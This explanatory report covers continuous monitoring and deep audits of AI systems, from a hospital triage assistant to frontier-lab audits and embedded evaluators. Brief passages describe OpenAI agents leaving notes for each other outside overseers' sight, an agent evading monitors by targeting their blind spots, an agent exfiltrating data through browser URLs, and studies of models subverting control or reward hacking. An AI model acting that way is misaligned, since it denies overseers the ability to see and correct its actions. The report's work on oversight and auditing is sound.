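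These figures hold only if the reviewed cases are a random sample, the verdicts are correct, and one failure doesn't make the next more likely. The last condition might not hold in a bad flu week. Uncertainty of this kind seems to get little attention. One participant in the workshops that Rao and colleagues held for NIST called recording it "extremely important and underappreciated, in fact, ignored".

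### From a legal requirement to a conformity status

So far the hospital has chosen its own measure and limit, but a law can also set requirements. ETSI's *Continuous Auditing Based Conformity Assessment for AI-enabled systems* (2026), a technical specification from one of Europe's official standards bodies, sets out a procedure for turning such requirements into automated checks. It is meant to help companies show they comply with rules such as the EU's AI Act, although ETSI acknowledges that the Act doesn't require this method.

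The procedure begins with two preparatory stages. In scoping, the organisation gathers all the requirements that apply to its system into one document, the conformity specification. If requirements conflict, binding law takes precedence, followed by harmonised standards, then industry practice and internal policy. In the second stage, operationalisation, the organisation works from broad qualities such as privacy to specific risks, then to requirements, metrics and methods of measurement. Each metric needs a unit, and any threshold needs a justification based on how people will use the system. The result is a file that people can read and software can use directly as its settings.

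One of ETSI's worked examples is about an assistant that summarises customer-support tickets and drafts replies. The risk is that it will reveal personal details, such as names and email addresses.

| Stage | In the support-ticket example |
|---|---|
| Legal sources | Article 25 of the EU's data protection law (GDPR) and Article 15 of the AI Act |
| Conformity specification | Prevent readable personal data in outputs and logs |
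| Qualities | Privacy and accountability |
| Requirement | No readable personal data in answers or logs, checked weekly and at each deployment |
| Metric and threshold | Share of outputs and log entries with detected personal data, at most 0.5% |
| Measurement | A name-detecting model and a pattern search, run on logs and sampled outputs |
| Evidence | Scan results, kept for 180 days |
| Result for July 2025 | 0.3%, a pass |
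| Status | Conformant |

After this preparation, the assessment runs as a repeating cycle. Each cycle starts with a planned trigger, such as a date or a system update, or a reactive one, such as a drop in performance or a security anomaly. Every deployment of a new model also starts a cycle. Software then gathers evidence, takes the measurements, compares the results with the thresholds, and issues a report that links each finding to its requirement and evidence. The status can be compliant, partially compliant or non-compliant. If the system fails the assessment, the organisation takes corrective action, and the next cycle tests whether the action worked.

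Evidence from a live system includes logs, inputs and outputs, details of the model in use, performance figures, incident reports, and records of changes and settings. ETSI requires the organisation to keep every assessment result in encrypted, searchable storage and link it to the cycle that produced it.

A second worked example shows a failure. A retailer uses a model to forecast demand for thousands of products, and the organisation checks every day whether current data still resembles the data used in training. Its metric is the Population Stability Index, which divides the data into groups and compares each group's share now (*a*) with its share in training (*b*):

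PSI = sum over all groups of (*a* − *b*) × ln(*a*/*b*)

The index is zero when nothing has changed. In the example the limit is 0.20, and the index has been above it for three days in a row, reaching 0.27. The status changes to "non-conformant (temporary)", and the report sets a date about a week later for retraining the model on recent data.

Suppose 30 per cent of the patients in the triage assistant's training data were under 40, 50 per cent were aged 40 to 65, and 20 per cent were older. If the shares at the hospital became 20, 40 and 40 per cent, the index would be just over 0.20. So the share of older patients would have to double before the alert went off. Even then, the index would show only that the patients had changed, and the assistant's suggestions might still be right.

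The support-ticket example has weaknesses that a real audit should avoid. Its requirement permits no personal data, while its metric permits 0.5 per cent. ETSI explains, reasonably, that a limit of zero is often impractical because detection tools raise false alarms. But a result of 0.3 per cent could then be all false alarms or all real leaks, and the example doesn't include a human check to tell them apart.

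The sample report also omits the number of outputs the software scanned. If it found three leaks in 1,000 outputs, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 0.9 per cent, well above the limit. If it found 30 in 10,000, the true rate would probably be below 0.45 per cent, and the pass would be much more convincing. Under the specification, organisations should document this kind of uncertainty. When a measuring tool contains AI, as the name detector does and a triage grader would, the assessment must also cover the tool's own uncertainty.

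The organisation under assessment also has much control over the result. It defines the scope, leads the choice of metrics and runs the measuring software. When it assesses itself, it also records its own status. An outside assessor may verify the scope and metrics, and should, because the choice of metric can decide the verdict. Vadlamani and colleagues cite COMPAS, a tool that American courts used to predict reoffending. The news organisation ProPublica found that it wrongly labelled Black defendants as high-risk more often than others. The developer replied that it met a different standard of fairness, under which a given score should correspond to the same risk for every group. An automated monitor could have passed or failed COMPAS every day, depending on which standard it was set to use.

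ETSI also describes a more ambitious use of the method, a "living certificate". A certification body's software would process the evidence continuously and could renew or revoke the certificate automatically. When a system combines parts from several companies, one company's assessment could include a request for a supplier's current status. The hospital's monitor could then query the host's system each day to check whether the model still conformed. The result would still depend on the metrics and limits the host had chosen.

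### How well tested are these methods?

The individual techniques are mostly well understood, but there is much less evidence that complete monitoring systems work in live use. Naveed and colleagues reviewed 94 sources, 78 of which presented a monitoring method or tool. Of these, 45 included no formal evaluation, 24 reported tests offline or under controlled conditions, and only nine evaluated monitoring in live production. Most of the evidence on generative AI came from outside academic research and consisted largely of vendors' claims.

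A hospital that buys a monitoring product may therefore find it hard to learn how many faults the product misses. The hospital could test this itself by adding known faults to a copy of the system and counting how many the monitor catches. For example, it could remove blood pressure from some old cases or replace the model with a weaker one. This would at least show whether the alerts work, though it would not cover faults that nobody thought of.

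The practitioners who spoke to Rao and colleagues described several other technical gaps:

- They lacked standards against which to judge a monitoring system, and one asked whether anybody had assessed the commercial tools.
- They were often unsure what to measure. Different uses need different metrics, which makes it hard to build one tool for all of them.
- Some did not know what they were supposed to do with an anomaly once a monitor had found it.
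- They wanted to review system logs without invading users' privacy. Removing names may not be enough, since the times and details of someone's activity can reveal who they are.

Rao and colleagues also list drift detection and logging across distributed infrastructure as challenges. The hospital faces both, because its records and the host's are on different servers controlled by different organisations. *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* suggests that practitioners elsewhere share this concern. The researchers asked 128 practitioners to rate 43 requirements drawn from the literature, and the practitioners' comments led to one more, on external components and suppliers. Nobody has yet tested whether meeting these requirements makes real audits more effective.

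## What does continuous monitoring demand of an organisation?

At 3 am on a Sunday, the hospital's monitor might raise an alarm because doctors have judged too many of the triage assistant's suggestions unsafe. Software can send the alarm to somebody's phone, but a person has to decide whether nurses should keep using the assistant until Monday. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026), which proposes a way for outsiders to assess AI systems, includes two questions for an organisation's leaders about who is monitoring the system and what would cause them to shut it down.

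### Who decides, and with what authority

Naveed and colleagues argue that monitoring depends on accurate detection, clear responsibilities and the organisation's ability to act. Staff at the hospital might divide the decisions like this.

| Decision | Who might make it | Authority they need |
|---|---|---|
| Which measures and limits to use | A senior emergency doctor, advised by a data scientist | To set the limits and refuse changes to them |
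| Whether a flagged suggestion was unsafe | Doctors with time set aside for reviews | To read the patient's records |
| Why failures have risen | The senior doctor, the data scientist and an IT engineer | To get version records and settings from IT and the host |
| Whether to restrict, stop or reverse the system | A named manager on duty at any hour | To act at once, without asking whoever bought the assistant |
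| Whether to start it again | A committee with members from outside the department | To keep the assistant off until there is evidence of a fix |

Choosing the limit is a medical judgement. With 73,000 patients a year, a limit of 1 per cent allows up to 730 unsafe suggestions. A data scientist can calculate how quickly a test would detect a higher rate, but someone responsible for patients should decide whether 730 is acceptable.

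Finding the cause of an alarm takes several kinds of knowledge, since failures may appear to rise because the host changed the model or because a new reviewer is stricter. The Institute for Healthcare Improvement (IHI) describes organisations that make a clinical lead, a data scientist and an IT professional jointly responsible for each model.

The power to switch off the assistant is of little use if the department can't manage without it. If the assistant saves nurses two minutes per patient, switching it off adds nearly seven hours of work a day, so a duty manager with no spare nurses may well leave it on.

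### How Norway's health directorate assigns the duties

Helsedirektoratet's *Roles and responsibilities*, guidance from Norway's health directorate, gives a fuller example. An organisation's management has overall responsibility for the quality of its health service. For larger organisations, the directorate suggests a group that divides the work on AI systems:

- Operations and IT staff keep the system stable and secure, coordinate updates and maintain the logs.
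- A clinical expert checks that the system works as expected, trains other users and reports errors.
- Privacy, security and legal specialists handle compliance, mostly outside day-to-day operations.
- Information managers look after the quality of the data the system uses.
- The system owner is responsible for whether the system delivers value and meets the organisation's goals and rules.

The EU's AI Act also requires human oversight of high-risk systems, and the directorate says the person overseeing a system needs the competence, support and authority to do so. Vestre Viken, a Norwegian hospital trust, has appointed radiologists with special expertise in its AI system.

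Helsedirektoratet recommends testing new model versions on a fixed dataset, validating the system periodically against clinical data, and comparing its predictions with what happened to patients. This takes staff time, and Helsedirektoratet advises organisations to assess changes in workload and the need for training and new roles when they introduce a system. Its list of duties doesn't specify who may suspend a system at night, so a hospital that adopted the list would have to add that.

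### How many people it takes to read the flags

The host with a million cases a day gets about 1,000 false flags and nine true ones from its first automated check. If a reviewer needs five minutes for each flag and reads for seven hours a day, the host needs about 12 reviewers to read them all. The choice of checks therefore makes a large difference to staffing.

| Checks in use | Flags a day | Reading time | Reviewers needed each day |
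|---|---|---|---|
| First check alone | About 1,000 | 84 hours | 12 |
| Second check that repeats half of the false alarms | About 500 | 42 hours | 6 |
| Second check with independent errors | 18 | 1.5 hours | 1, for part of the day |

The service runs every day, but reviewers usually work five days a week. Keeping 12 reviewers on duty each day therefore requires about 17 employees, before allowing for holidays and illness.

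Somebody then has to investigate the true flags. At two hours each, the eight true flags left each day after the second check would take 16 hours, far longer than reading all 18 flags. Better software can remove most of the reading but not the investigations.

Suppose the host has only enough staff for four reviewers a day. They can read 336 flags, which leaves about 670 unread. If they work through the flags in order, after 30 days they will have a backlog of about 20,000 and be reading flags that are 20 days old. The monitor still detects each problem within seconds, but by then nobody learns of it for nearly three weeks. If they try to keep up instead, they have 100 seconds for each flag.

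### What a higher threshold hides

The host's easiest option is to raise the threshold, the score above which the monitor flags a case, until only the 336 most suspicious cases remain. This can be sensible, because cases with higher scores should be more likely to be real failures.

But the higher threshold hides the failures that look most like normal cases. Suppose the monitor catches nine failures a day. Five have high scores, perhaps because the assistant told patients with obvious heart attacks to wait. The other four involve early infections with nearly normal readings, and they score just above the old threshold. With the higher threshold, the monitor catches only the first five, so reviewers never see the kind of failure that involves early infections.

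If the four reviewers had kept the old threshold and read a random third of the flags, they would have had about an 80 per cent chance of seeing at least one of the infection cases on the first day. The host can keep the higher threshold and still get some of this benefit by using 34 of the 336 daily reviews on a random sample of the flags it now discards. That would give it about a 94 per cent chance of finding an infection case within two weeks.

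The higher threshold raises the share of flags that are true from 0.9 to 1.5 per cent, but it also raises the share of failures the monitor misses from one in ten to five in ten. A manager who sees only the first figure will think the monitor has improved. *Policy Cards* (2025), which proposes machine-readable rules for AI agents, includes a similar target for an illustrative triage system, requiring that clinicians judge 90 per cent of its escalations to have been worthwhile. A team could meet that target by escalating only obvious cases.

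For this reason, organisations need a limit on missed failures as well as on false alarms. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) recommends setting both limits, then recalibrating thresholds regularly, such as monthly or quarterly, and after events such as model updates. It also recommends human review of high-severity alerts.

### Does alert fatigue make monitoring nominal?

A critic could say that constant monitoring soon becomes a formality, because people who see hundreds of false alarms stop paying attention. The host's figures make this plausible. Each of its 12 reviewers would read 84 flags a day and find fewer than one true flag on average, so a reviewer who dismissed every flag unread would be right 99 per cent of the time.

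The objection is much weaker for monitors that track an overall rate. The hospital's running test of its failure rate would produce about one false alarm a year, which is unlikely to tire anyone. Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, argue for tests of this type, with explicit guarantees on error rates. But such a test can't identify which patient needs help now, so a host that wants to step in before harm occurs still has to flag individual cases.

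The organisation can measure whether the people reviewing those flags are still paying attention. It could slip 20 known failures into the queue each day, which would add less than two hours of reading. If reviewers normally catch 18 a day but catch only 10 a day one week, they are probably missing many real failures too.

*ClinGuard* (2026), a proposed framework for AI that coordinates patient care, includes alert fatigue in what it monitors. It also requires immediate review when the AI component that proposes actions and the one that criticises them almost always agree. An automatic circuit breaker can reduce what the system may do without a person. This would at least stop an organisation from giving an AI system more freedom while its checks were failing, but measuring fatigue doesn't provide the missing reviewers.

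### What practitioners told NIST about incentives, money and skills

Participants in the workshops that Rao and colleagues held for NIST gave several reasons why organisations don't build this capacity, some of them commercial. Companies have little reason to build monitoring features unless customers will pay for them, and one participant described a "move fast and break things" mindset even in fields where mistakes have serious consequences.

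Participants also raised two ways people choose the wrong measures. Under Goodhart's law, a measure becomes unreliable once people are under pressure to improve it, as with the share of true flags above. The streetlight effect is the habit of looking where data is easy to find. A hospital might track response times because its servers already record them, and neglect missed infections because finding them takes doctors' time.

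Slow internal procedures can also hinder monitoring. One participant complained that months can pass before an organisation approves a low-risk study or a new employee can start work. By then, the host may have replaced the model.

Cost came up repeatedly, especially the cost of monitoring AI agents that work on long tasks and of any monitoring that needs a person. Rao and colleagues also cite a prediction by Baker and colleagues that developers may have to accept slightly weaker models or higher running costs, a "monitorability tax", so that people can still monitor their agents.

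Money isn't enough if an organisation can't find or train AI experts. A participant warned that an organisation with too few of them could end up with "blind spots and overconfidence". It might not know which measures matter, and so would not know what its dashboard leaves out.

Rao and colleagues list questions on which the field has not reached agreement. The last column applies them to the hospital.

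| Question | What remains unsettled | A decision for the hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Who? | Who monitors, who fixes incidents, and how to spare users the burden | Whether nurses must report bad suggestions or someone else looks for them |
| What? | Whether existing metrics are enough, and when an AI feature is too minor to monitor | Whether to monitor the AI that books appointments as well |
| When? | Whether dates or events should set the cadence, and when to stop | Whether to review more cases after each model update |
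| Why? | How monitoring fits into wider risk management | Whether the results can end the contract or only inform staff |
| How? | How to combine automated checks with human ones | How many of the grader's verdicts doctors should check |

One participant asked, "If anything is found, who can act on it?" This is perhaps the most important question for the hospital to settle before it buys any software, because the answers to other questions matter less if nobody can act on what the monitoring finds.

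### How many hospitals check their AI tools

The workshops don't show how common these problems are. The best figures for ordinary deployers come from *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025), a US government analysis of a national hospital survey. In 2024, 71 per cent of hospitals used predictive AI, such as software that estimates a patient's risk of sepsis, within their electronic health records.

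Among those hospitals, 82 per cent had tested at least some tools for accuracy on their own data, 74 per cent had tested for bias, and 79 per cent had evaluated or monitored tools after adoption. Fewer had done so for all or most of their tools, at 71, 57 and 58 per cent respectively. At another 18 per cent, the respondent didn't know whether the hospital checked tools after adoption, even though the survey went to the person who knew most about its health IT.

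Smaller and independent hospitals did less to evaluate or monitor their tools after adoption. The shares below appear to count hospitals that did either for all or most of their tools.

| Type of hospital | Share |
|---|---|
| Large (400 beds or more) | 65% |
| Small (under 100 beds) | 53% |
| Critical access (very small and remote) | 47% |
| Part of a multi-hospital system | 62% |
| Independent | 38% |

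The gap between independent hospitals and those in a hospital system is twice as large as the gap between small and large hospitals. One likely reason is that hospitals in a system can share one team of data scientists. If so, small hospitals might benefit more from a shared monitoring service than from another set of guidelines.

These figures probably overstate how much continuous monitoring takes place. The survey asked about "post-implementation evaluation or monitoring", so a single check after installation would count. Hospitals reported on themselves, and about half of those invited responded. Stanford's institute for human-centred AI says that most AI systems used in radiology lack robust performance monitoring. Hospitals often can't rely on manufacturers to monitor these tools either. Dolin and colleagues cite a review in which only 9 per cent of AI healthcare tools registered with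 the US Food and Drug Administration had a plan for surveillance after deployment.

Responsibility is often shared. In the survey by Chang and colleagues, 74 per cent of hospitals said more than one person or group was accountable for evaluating predictive AI, and a quarter named four. This could mean that several experts cooperate, or that each expects another to act. HIT Consultant (2025) reports a survey by Black Book, a market research firm, in which 33 per cent of hospitals said ownership was unclear between IT, quality and safety, and compliance teams.

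Black Book also asked 182 hospital leaders about their budgets. According to Advisory Board (2025), the median hospital planned to spend 4.2 per cent of its IT quality or safety budget on AI governance and safety in 2026. Large health systems planned 6.8 per cent and small hospitals 2.3 per cent. A commercial survey of this size is only a rough guide, but its results fit IHI's view that most health systems don't yet have the staff or funding for comprehensive monitoring.

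The amount to monitor is growing. Richwine, Everson and Nong (2026) found that 77 per cent of hospitals used generative AI in 2025, up from 32 per cent a year earlier (*Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals*). Hospitals that used AI reported an average of about nine of the 16 uses on the survey's list. If each use took half a working day a week to monitor, nine would occupy one person almost full time. Richwine and colleagues expect the pace of adoption to make it harder to build a workforce and effective governance, though their study gives no figures on monitoring.

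### Will an organisation act on its own bad news?

Even a well-staffed organisation may prefer not to act. Two weeks before the Hugging Face breach, for example, OpenAI's staff let a test continue after a correct alert. A workshop participant asked NIST how anyone could trust companies' internal compliance monitoring when so many compliance failures occur.

One way to prepare is to decide in advance how to respond when monitoring finds a problem. *Monitoring Deployed AI Systems in Health Care* (Keyes, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a framework, now used by Stanford Health Care, that is built on a mandate to take specific actions when a system fails to behave as intended. Stanford Health Care uses the results when deciding whether to update, modify or retire systems. In the triage example from *Policy Cards*, some events trigger a planned rollback without debate about their importance,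 such as the system rating a patient without their vital signs or issuing a prescription by itself.

*Clinical AI Beyond Development*, a review of the medical literature, finds that monitoring was more likely to lead to action when organisations had linked it to corrective steps and could interpret the signals locally. *Beyond Model Development in Healthcare AI*, another such review, recommends explicit criteria for restricting, suspending or retiring a system, but presents this as an idea from other reviews, not a validated standard.

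Automatic responses will sometimes stop a working system because of a false alarm. This seems tolerable for the hospital, where one false alarm a year that takes three days to investigate would give nurses about 20 extra hours of work. A host whose service supports hundreds of hospitals would cause far more disruption by stopping, so switching back to the previous model version might be better.

A harder problem is that the people who set a limit can also change it. If the failure rate reaches 2 per cent, a manager who wants to keep the assistant can raise the limit from 1 to 2 per cent, and the alarm will stop. To make this more difficult, the hospital can record who changed each limit and why, and require approval from someone who doesn't answer to that manager. Outside scrutiny could also help. HIT Consultant (2026) reports that the Joint Commission, which accredits US hospitals, launched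 a certification in June 2026 that covers AI governance and the monitoring of safety performance. But if the hospital's chief executive overrules both the manager and the approver, only people who are allowed to read the record will be able to see in it what happened.

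## Can continuous monitoring replace deep audits?

Daily checks by software and doctors can probably replace one part of the audit the hospital pays for each March, the estimate of how often the triage assistant is right. Doctors who review 20 random cases a day would judge 7,300 a year instead of the audit's few hundred, so their estimate would be both more precise and more recent. But a monitor works only on the records it receives, and much of what makes an AI system unsafe never appears in them.

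### What each kind of check can see

The hospital's monitor should raise an alert if the assistant starts to miss heart attacks. It would not reveal that the developer had tested the model on cases from its training data, that managers had overruled safety staff who wanted to delay a release, or that an intruder could copy the model's weights. An auditor can look for these problems by reading training records, interviewing staff and testing the developer's security.

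Developers also run models that no customer uses, and these don't appear in the hospital's traffic. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* examines the risks from AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI used internally. Each company gave METR, the nonprofit that later helped investigate the Hugging Face breach, access to its most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought.

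A deep audit isn't enough either, because it can't detect behavior that starts after it ends. METR's assessment covered 16 February to 16 March 2026, and OpenAI's agents didn't start leaving notes for each other in the shared package store until May.

An auditor can also judge whether a company's reasoning is sound. METR (2026) reviewed the part of Anthropic's February risk report on AI's role in AI research and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about how people used its model, and METR criticised the survey's sample size, framing and level of detail. Monitoring alerts would not have revealed these weaknesses, because no system had malfunctioned.

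### Testing the monitor with planted cases

The more an organisation relies on a monitor, the more it needs someone to check the monitor. The hospital can slip known failures into the queue to see whether its reviewers are still paying attention. An auditor can use the same method to test the whole monitor.

At the hospital, the auditor could write records of invented patients, each with an unsafe suggestion, and feed them to the monitor among the day's real records. Nurses would never see them. Someone outside the monitoring team would keep a list of the planted records so that the hospital could later remove them from its failure rate. The records would have to look real, because a grader or reviewer who recognises a test may treat it differently.

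Suppose the auditor plants 60 cases of each of three faults. The last column gives the 95 per cent range for the monitor's true sensitivity to each fault.

| Planted fault | Flagged, out of 60 | Plausible sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| Obvious heart attack marked as able to wait | 60 | 94–100% |
| Suggestion made without a blood pressure reading | 54 | 80–95% |
| Early infection with nearly normal readings | 24 | 29–53% |

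Overall the monitor caught 77 per cent, but that figure depends on the mix of cases the auditor chose. If the auditor had planted only heart attacks, the monitor would have caught 100 per cent. The auditor should report the detection rate for each fault separately, and should plant unusual but safe cases to measure the false-alarm rate.

The test can continue after the alert, with the auditor recording when each planted case went in, when the monitor flagged it, when a person read the flag, and when someone with the authority to stop the system made a decision. OpenAI's monitoring on 27 June would have passed the first part of this test because the alert was correct, but failed the last part because staff let the run continue.

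A monitor's average performance matters less when it has to catch deliberate misbehaviour. An attacker, or an agent trying to avoid detection, will look for the type of case the monitor misses most often, so the auditor has to look for it too. METR (2026) ran an exercise of this kind on Anthropic's internal agent monitoring in March 2026 and found several new vulnerabilities, but none severely undermined the main claims of the relevant risk report.

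Planted cases can't show how often the faults happen to real patients, which takes real records.

### Does monitoring only record harm?

An accurate monitor may still raise its alert after the damage has occurred. In *The Two Boundaries*, McCann (2026) argues that organisations should control what AI systems can do before they act, and that observing them is no substitute.

McCann, of the company Mashin, gives the example of an agent that can send emails, search a database and browse the web. A filter checks its outgoing emails for sensitive information. The agent gets sensitive data from the database, writes it into a web address and opens that address in the browser, which the filter doesn't cover. Adding a filter for the browser would close that route but leave open any others that nobody had thought of.

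He bases the general claim on Rice's theorem, from 1953, which implies that no algorithm can decide, for every possible program, whether the program's behaviour will comply with a given policy. He proposes that the AI system only describe actions as requests, and that a single gate carry out or refuse each one. The gate only checks whether the request has permission, so it doesn't have to predict what the whole program will do.

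The theorem rules out a perfect check on all programs, but not a check that catches most violations. McCann accepts that several imperfect layers can be safe enough for many uses. His argument is strongest for actions that nobody can undo, such as sending patient data to a stranger. The hospital would be wise to put a gate in front of those actions.

A gate would do much less about the assistant's main risk, because "This patient can wait" is a permitted suggestion whether or not it is medically right. McCann says his argument concerns actions, and that other methods are needed for the quality of a model's answers. He also concedes that a gate enforces a bad policy as reliably as a good one. If OpenAI had put a gate in front of its package store, with a policy that let agents add files, the notes those agents left for each other might well have passed. Somebody would still have had to read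 the records to learn that the policy was wrong.

Monitoring can also prevent harm to later patients. In the earlier example, auditing monthly instead of yearly spared about 100,000 patients from assessment by a faulty assistant, but it did not protect those assessed before an audit found the fault. A check that runs before the nurse sees the assistant's suggestion could protect some of those patients too.

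### Certificates that lapse

Neither kind of check covers everything, so both are needed. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage and colleagues propose basing the frequency of each check on how fast its subject changes and how much a change could affect risk. Governance and security, for example, would get a deep assessment every six or twelve months. A lead auditor would combine the results of the different checks.

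Combining monitoring with audits also means deciding when new monitoring results invalidate an old audit. Brundage and colleagues propose that each certificate list the conditions on which it depends, such as the model version, the safety settings and the way customers reach the model. If one of these changed materially, the certificate would be automatically flagged or downgraded until an auditor reviewed the change. They point to similar rules in aviation, where an organisation that no longer meets the requirements has to seek an amendment to its approval. A simpler option is to give certificates a short expiry date.

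Under ETSI's "living certificate", software could renew a certificate as well as revoke it. Software that can only downgrade a certificate is safer, since a faulty monitor would then trigger an unnecessary review instead of certifying an unsafe system.

The hard part is deciding which changes are material, and Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that there is no agreed standard for this in AI. If any detected change cancelled the certificate, it would last about five and a half months on average at the rate of 2.2 changes a year that Chauvin and colleagues found for models hosted by Fireworks, and some reviews would concern trivial changes. If only a new model name cancelled it, the certificate for gpt-4.1 would have stayed valid while the answers Facchini measured shifted. A better rule might cancel the certificate when the monitor detects that the failure rate or another agreed measure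 has left its range.

### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues also define four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) by how much confidence an audit can justify. They designed the levels for companies that build the most capable models. They describe their cost estimates as very uncertain.

| Level | Length | Monitoring | Can detect | Can miss | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | None | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal; basic failures in safeguards | Gaps between documents and practice; undisclosed systems | $300,000–600,000 |
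| AAL-2, moderate | Months | Checks that the audited model is the one in use | Negligence; favourable test results picked from a larger set | Problems in areas nobody sampled; long-running concealment | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | Automated monitoring of behaviour, deployments and computing use | Most concealment; large undisclosed training runs | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
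| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident logs, hardware checks and constant monitoring of all systems relevant to risk | Deliberate deception, including small hidden training runs | Entirely new ways to evade checks | Several million dollars a year |

In this scheme, monitoring and access increase together. An AAL-3 auditor monitors continuously and may also examine any system, process or decision. A monitor attached to a declared model cannot detect undisclosed training runs, so the auditor looks for them by checking how the company used its computing power. If the company's chips did more work than its declared models required, it was also running something it had not declared.

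Conclusions at AAL-3 also depend on the monitoring working as intended, which has to be tested, for example with planted cases. At AAL-4, testers attack the verification tools themselves.

Repeated shallow audits may not save much money. An AAL-1 audit covers one system, and its conclusions soon go out of date. A developer that released four major models a year and bought an AAL-1 audit for each would spend between $1.2 million and $2.4 million. That is at least as much as the starting price of an AAL-2 audit, and the developer would still learn little about the company as a whole.

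Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as the next goal for the leading companies. In January 2026, they thought AAL-3 might be ready by early 2027 and AAL-4 by late 2027, if serious investment began soon. No one has yet tested whether audits at these levels detect what the table lists for them. The paper's many contributors also include staff of Apollo Research, METR and Transluce, which carry out such assessments and so have some interest in seeing more of them.

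### METR inside Anthropic

Embedded evaluators fall between occasional audits and full continuous verification. They work inside a company for an extended period, so they can follow events as they happen and still ask about training and governance.

On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced the most extensive arrangement so far. *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish all its safety information because some of it would help malicious actors or competitors. Instead, Anthropic gives outsiders deep access and lets them share evidence and conclusions.

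Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees have Anthropic hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as the company's own risk assessment teams. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of the models. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings on risks, incidents and company practices. It can require narrowly defined redactions, and METR can dispute these in public as long as it doesn't reveal what was removed. According to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, which relays a TechCrunch report, Anthropic also encourages its staff to share information with METR as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks.

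METR is the only evaluator in the highest of three tiers that Anthropic is developing:

- In the first tier, evaluators carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report on these terms.
- In the second, evaluators receive more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions they can challenge publicly.
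- In the third, they have employee-like access and similar publication rights to the second.

METR's position probably falls between AAL-2 and AAL-3 by the standards of Brundage and colleagues. Its continuing presence resembles AAL-3, but an AAL-3 auditor would have complete access to every model and the authority to examine anything.

### What the exclusion of customer data leaves unchecked

The ban on customer data protects people such as the hospital's patients, who never agreed to let METR read about their symptoms. It also keeps METR from seeing the best evidence of how a model performs in use. METR can study how Anthropic tests a new version and how its misuse monitor works, but it can't read a sample of real conversations to find out which failures the monitor missed or which of its flags were false.

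Anthropic itself will see less in some cases. In November 2026, it began to let business customers of its most capable models keep the records in their own cloud services. Metz reports in *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI* that Anthropic's software scans those records and alerts the customer to a possible problem. Anthropic also gets an alert but can't read the data behind it. Help Net Security notes in *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* (2026) that customers have to staff the alert queue themselves. If a customer dismisses a real attack as a false alarm, neither Anthropic nor METR can discover the mistake from the records.

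Planted cases could fill part of this gap. METR could open its own accounts, send requests that the monitor should flag, and count the alerts without accessing anyone else's data. This would measure the monitor's sensitivity to known kinds of misuse, but not how much misuse takes place.

An evaluator embedded at Anthropic also couldn't tell whether the triage assistant harms patients, because Anthropic doesn't have data on patient outcomes. The hospital would still need to do its own monitoring.

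### OpenAI's four agreements

*Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which OpenAI published on 16 November 2026, names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as the company's first embedded assessors. Each has a narrower task than METR has at Anthropic.

Apollo Research will investigate whether OpenAI's models try to subvert the methods that keep them, or their successors, under control. Its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) lists four topics: whether training encourages subversion, whether tests can provoke it, whether it happens when OpenAI uses the models internally, and whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind it. Six people will work inside OpenAI for four months.

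Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, will review OpenAI's own tests for problems such as deception, manipulation and reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score without doing the intended task. According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, the work starts in early December and lasts six weeks. Transluce accepts no payment, though OpenAI covers computing costs.

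METR's main task is to look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, including failures that the company's tests and monitors may have missed. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that METR would set its own priorities within the limits of that run and the agreed access. The two organisations have also preliminarily agreed on a separate test of OpenAI's monitors.

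Goodfire will study the internal workings of models during training. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that Goodfire's work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, although it will also publish what it learns. Mowshowitz thinks this looks much like contract work, and it is closer to engineering help than to an audit.

The table compares the three arrangements with the best-documented terms. Apollo's access terms come from UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, which relays another TechCrunch report. Apollo's publication terms come from its own statement, quoted by Mowshowitz.

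| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people | Six people | Staff whom OpenAI approves |
| Length | Ongoing | Four months | Six weeks |
| Access | Similar to Anthropic's risk assessment teams | Agreed claims, models and periods | A handful of models, selected tests, past transcripts and safety documents |
| Who talks to the evaluators | Staff, whom Anthropic encourages to share information | Employees selected by OpenAI; Apollo can suggest names | An OpenAI contact handles disputes, which can go up to a board committee |
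| Publication | No veto; narrow redactions that METR can dispute | Two reports; OpenAI may request redactions, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable | Transluce controls the text, but OpenAI may request redactions |

The publication rules could keep serious problems hidden from the public. Transluce will have access to at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it can't publish results about such models. In July 2026, OpenAI described failures that appeared during limited internal use of a new model. Transluce could not have published a similar finding while the model stayed internal. However, it will send its full report to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

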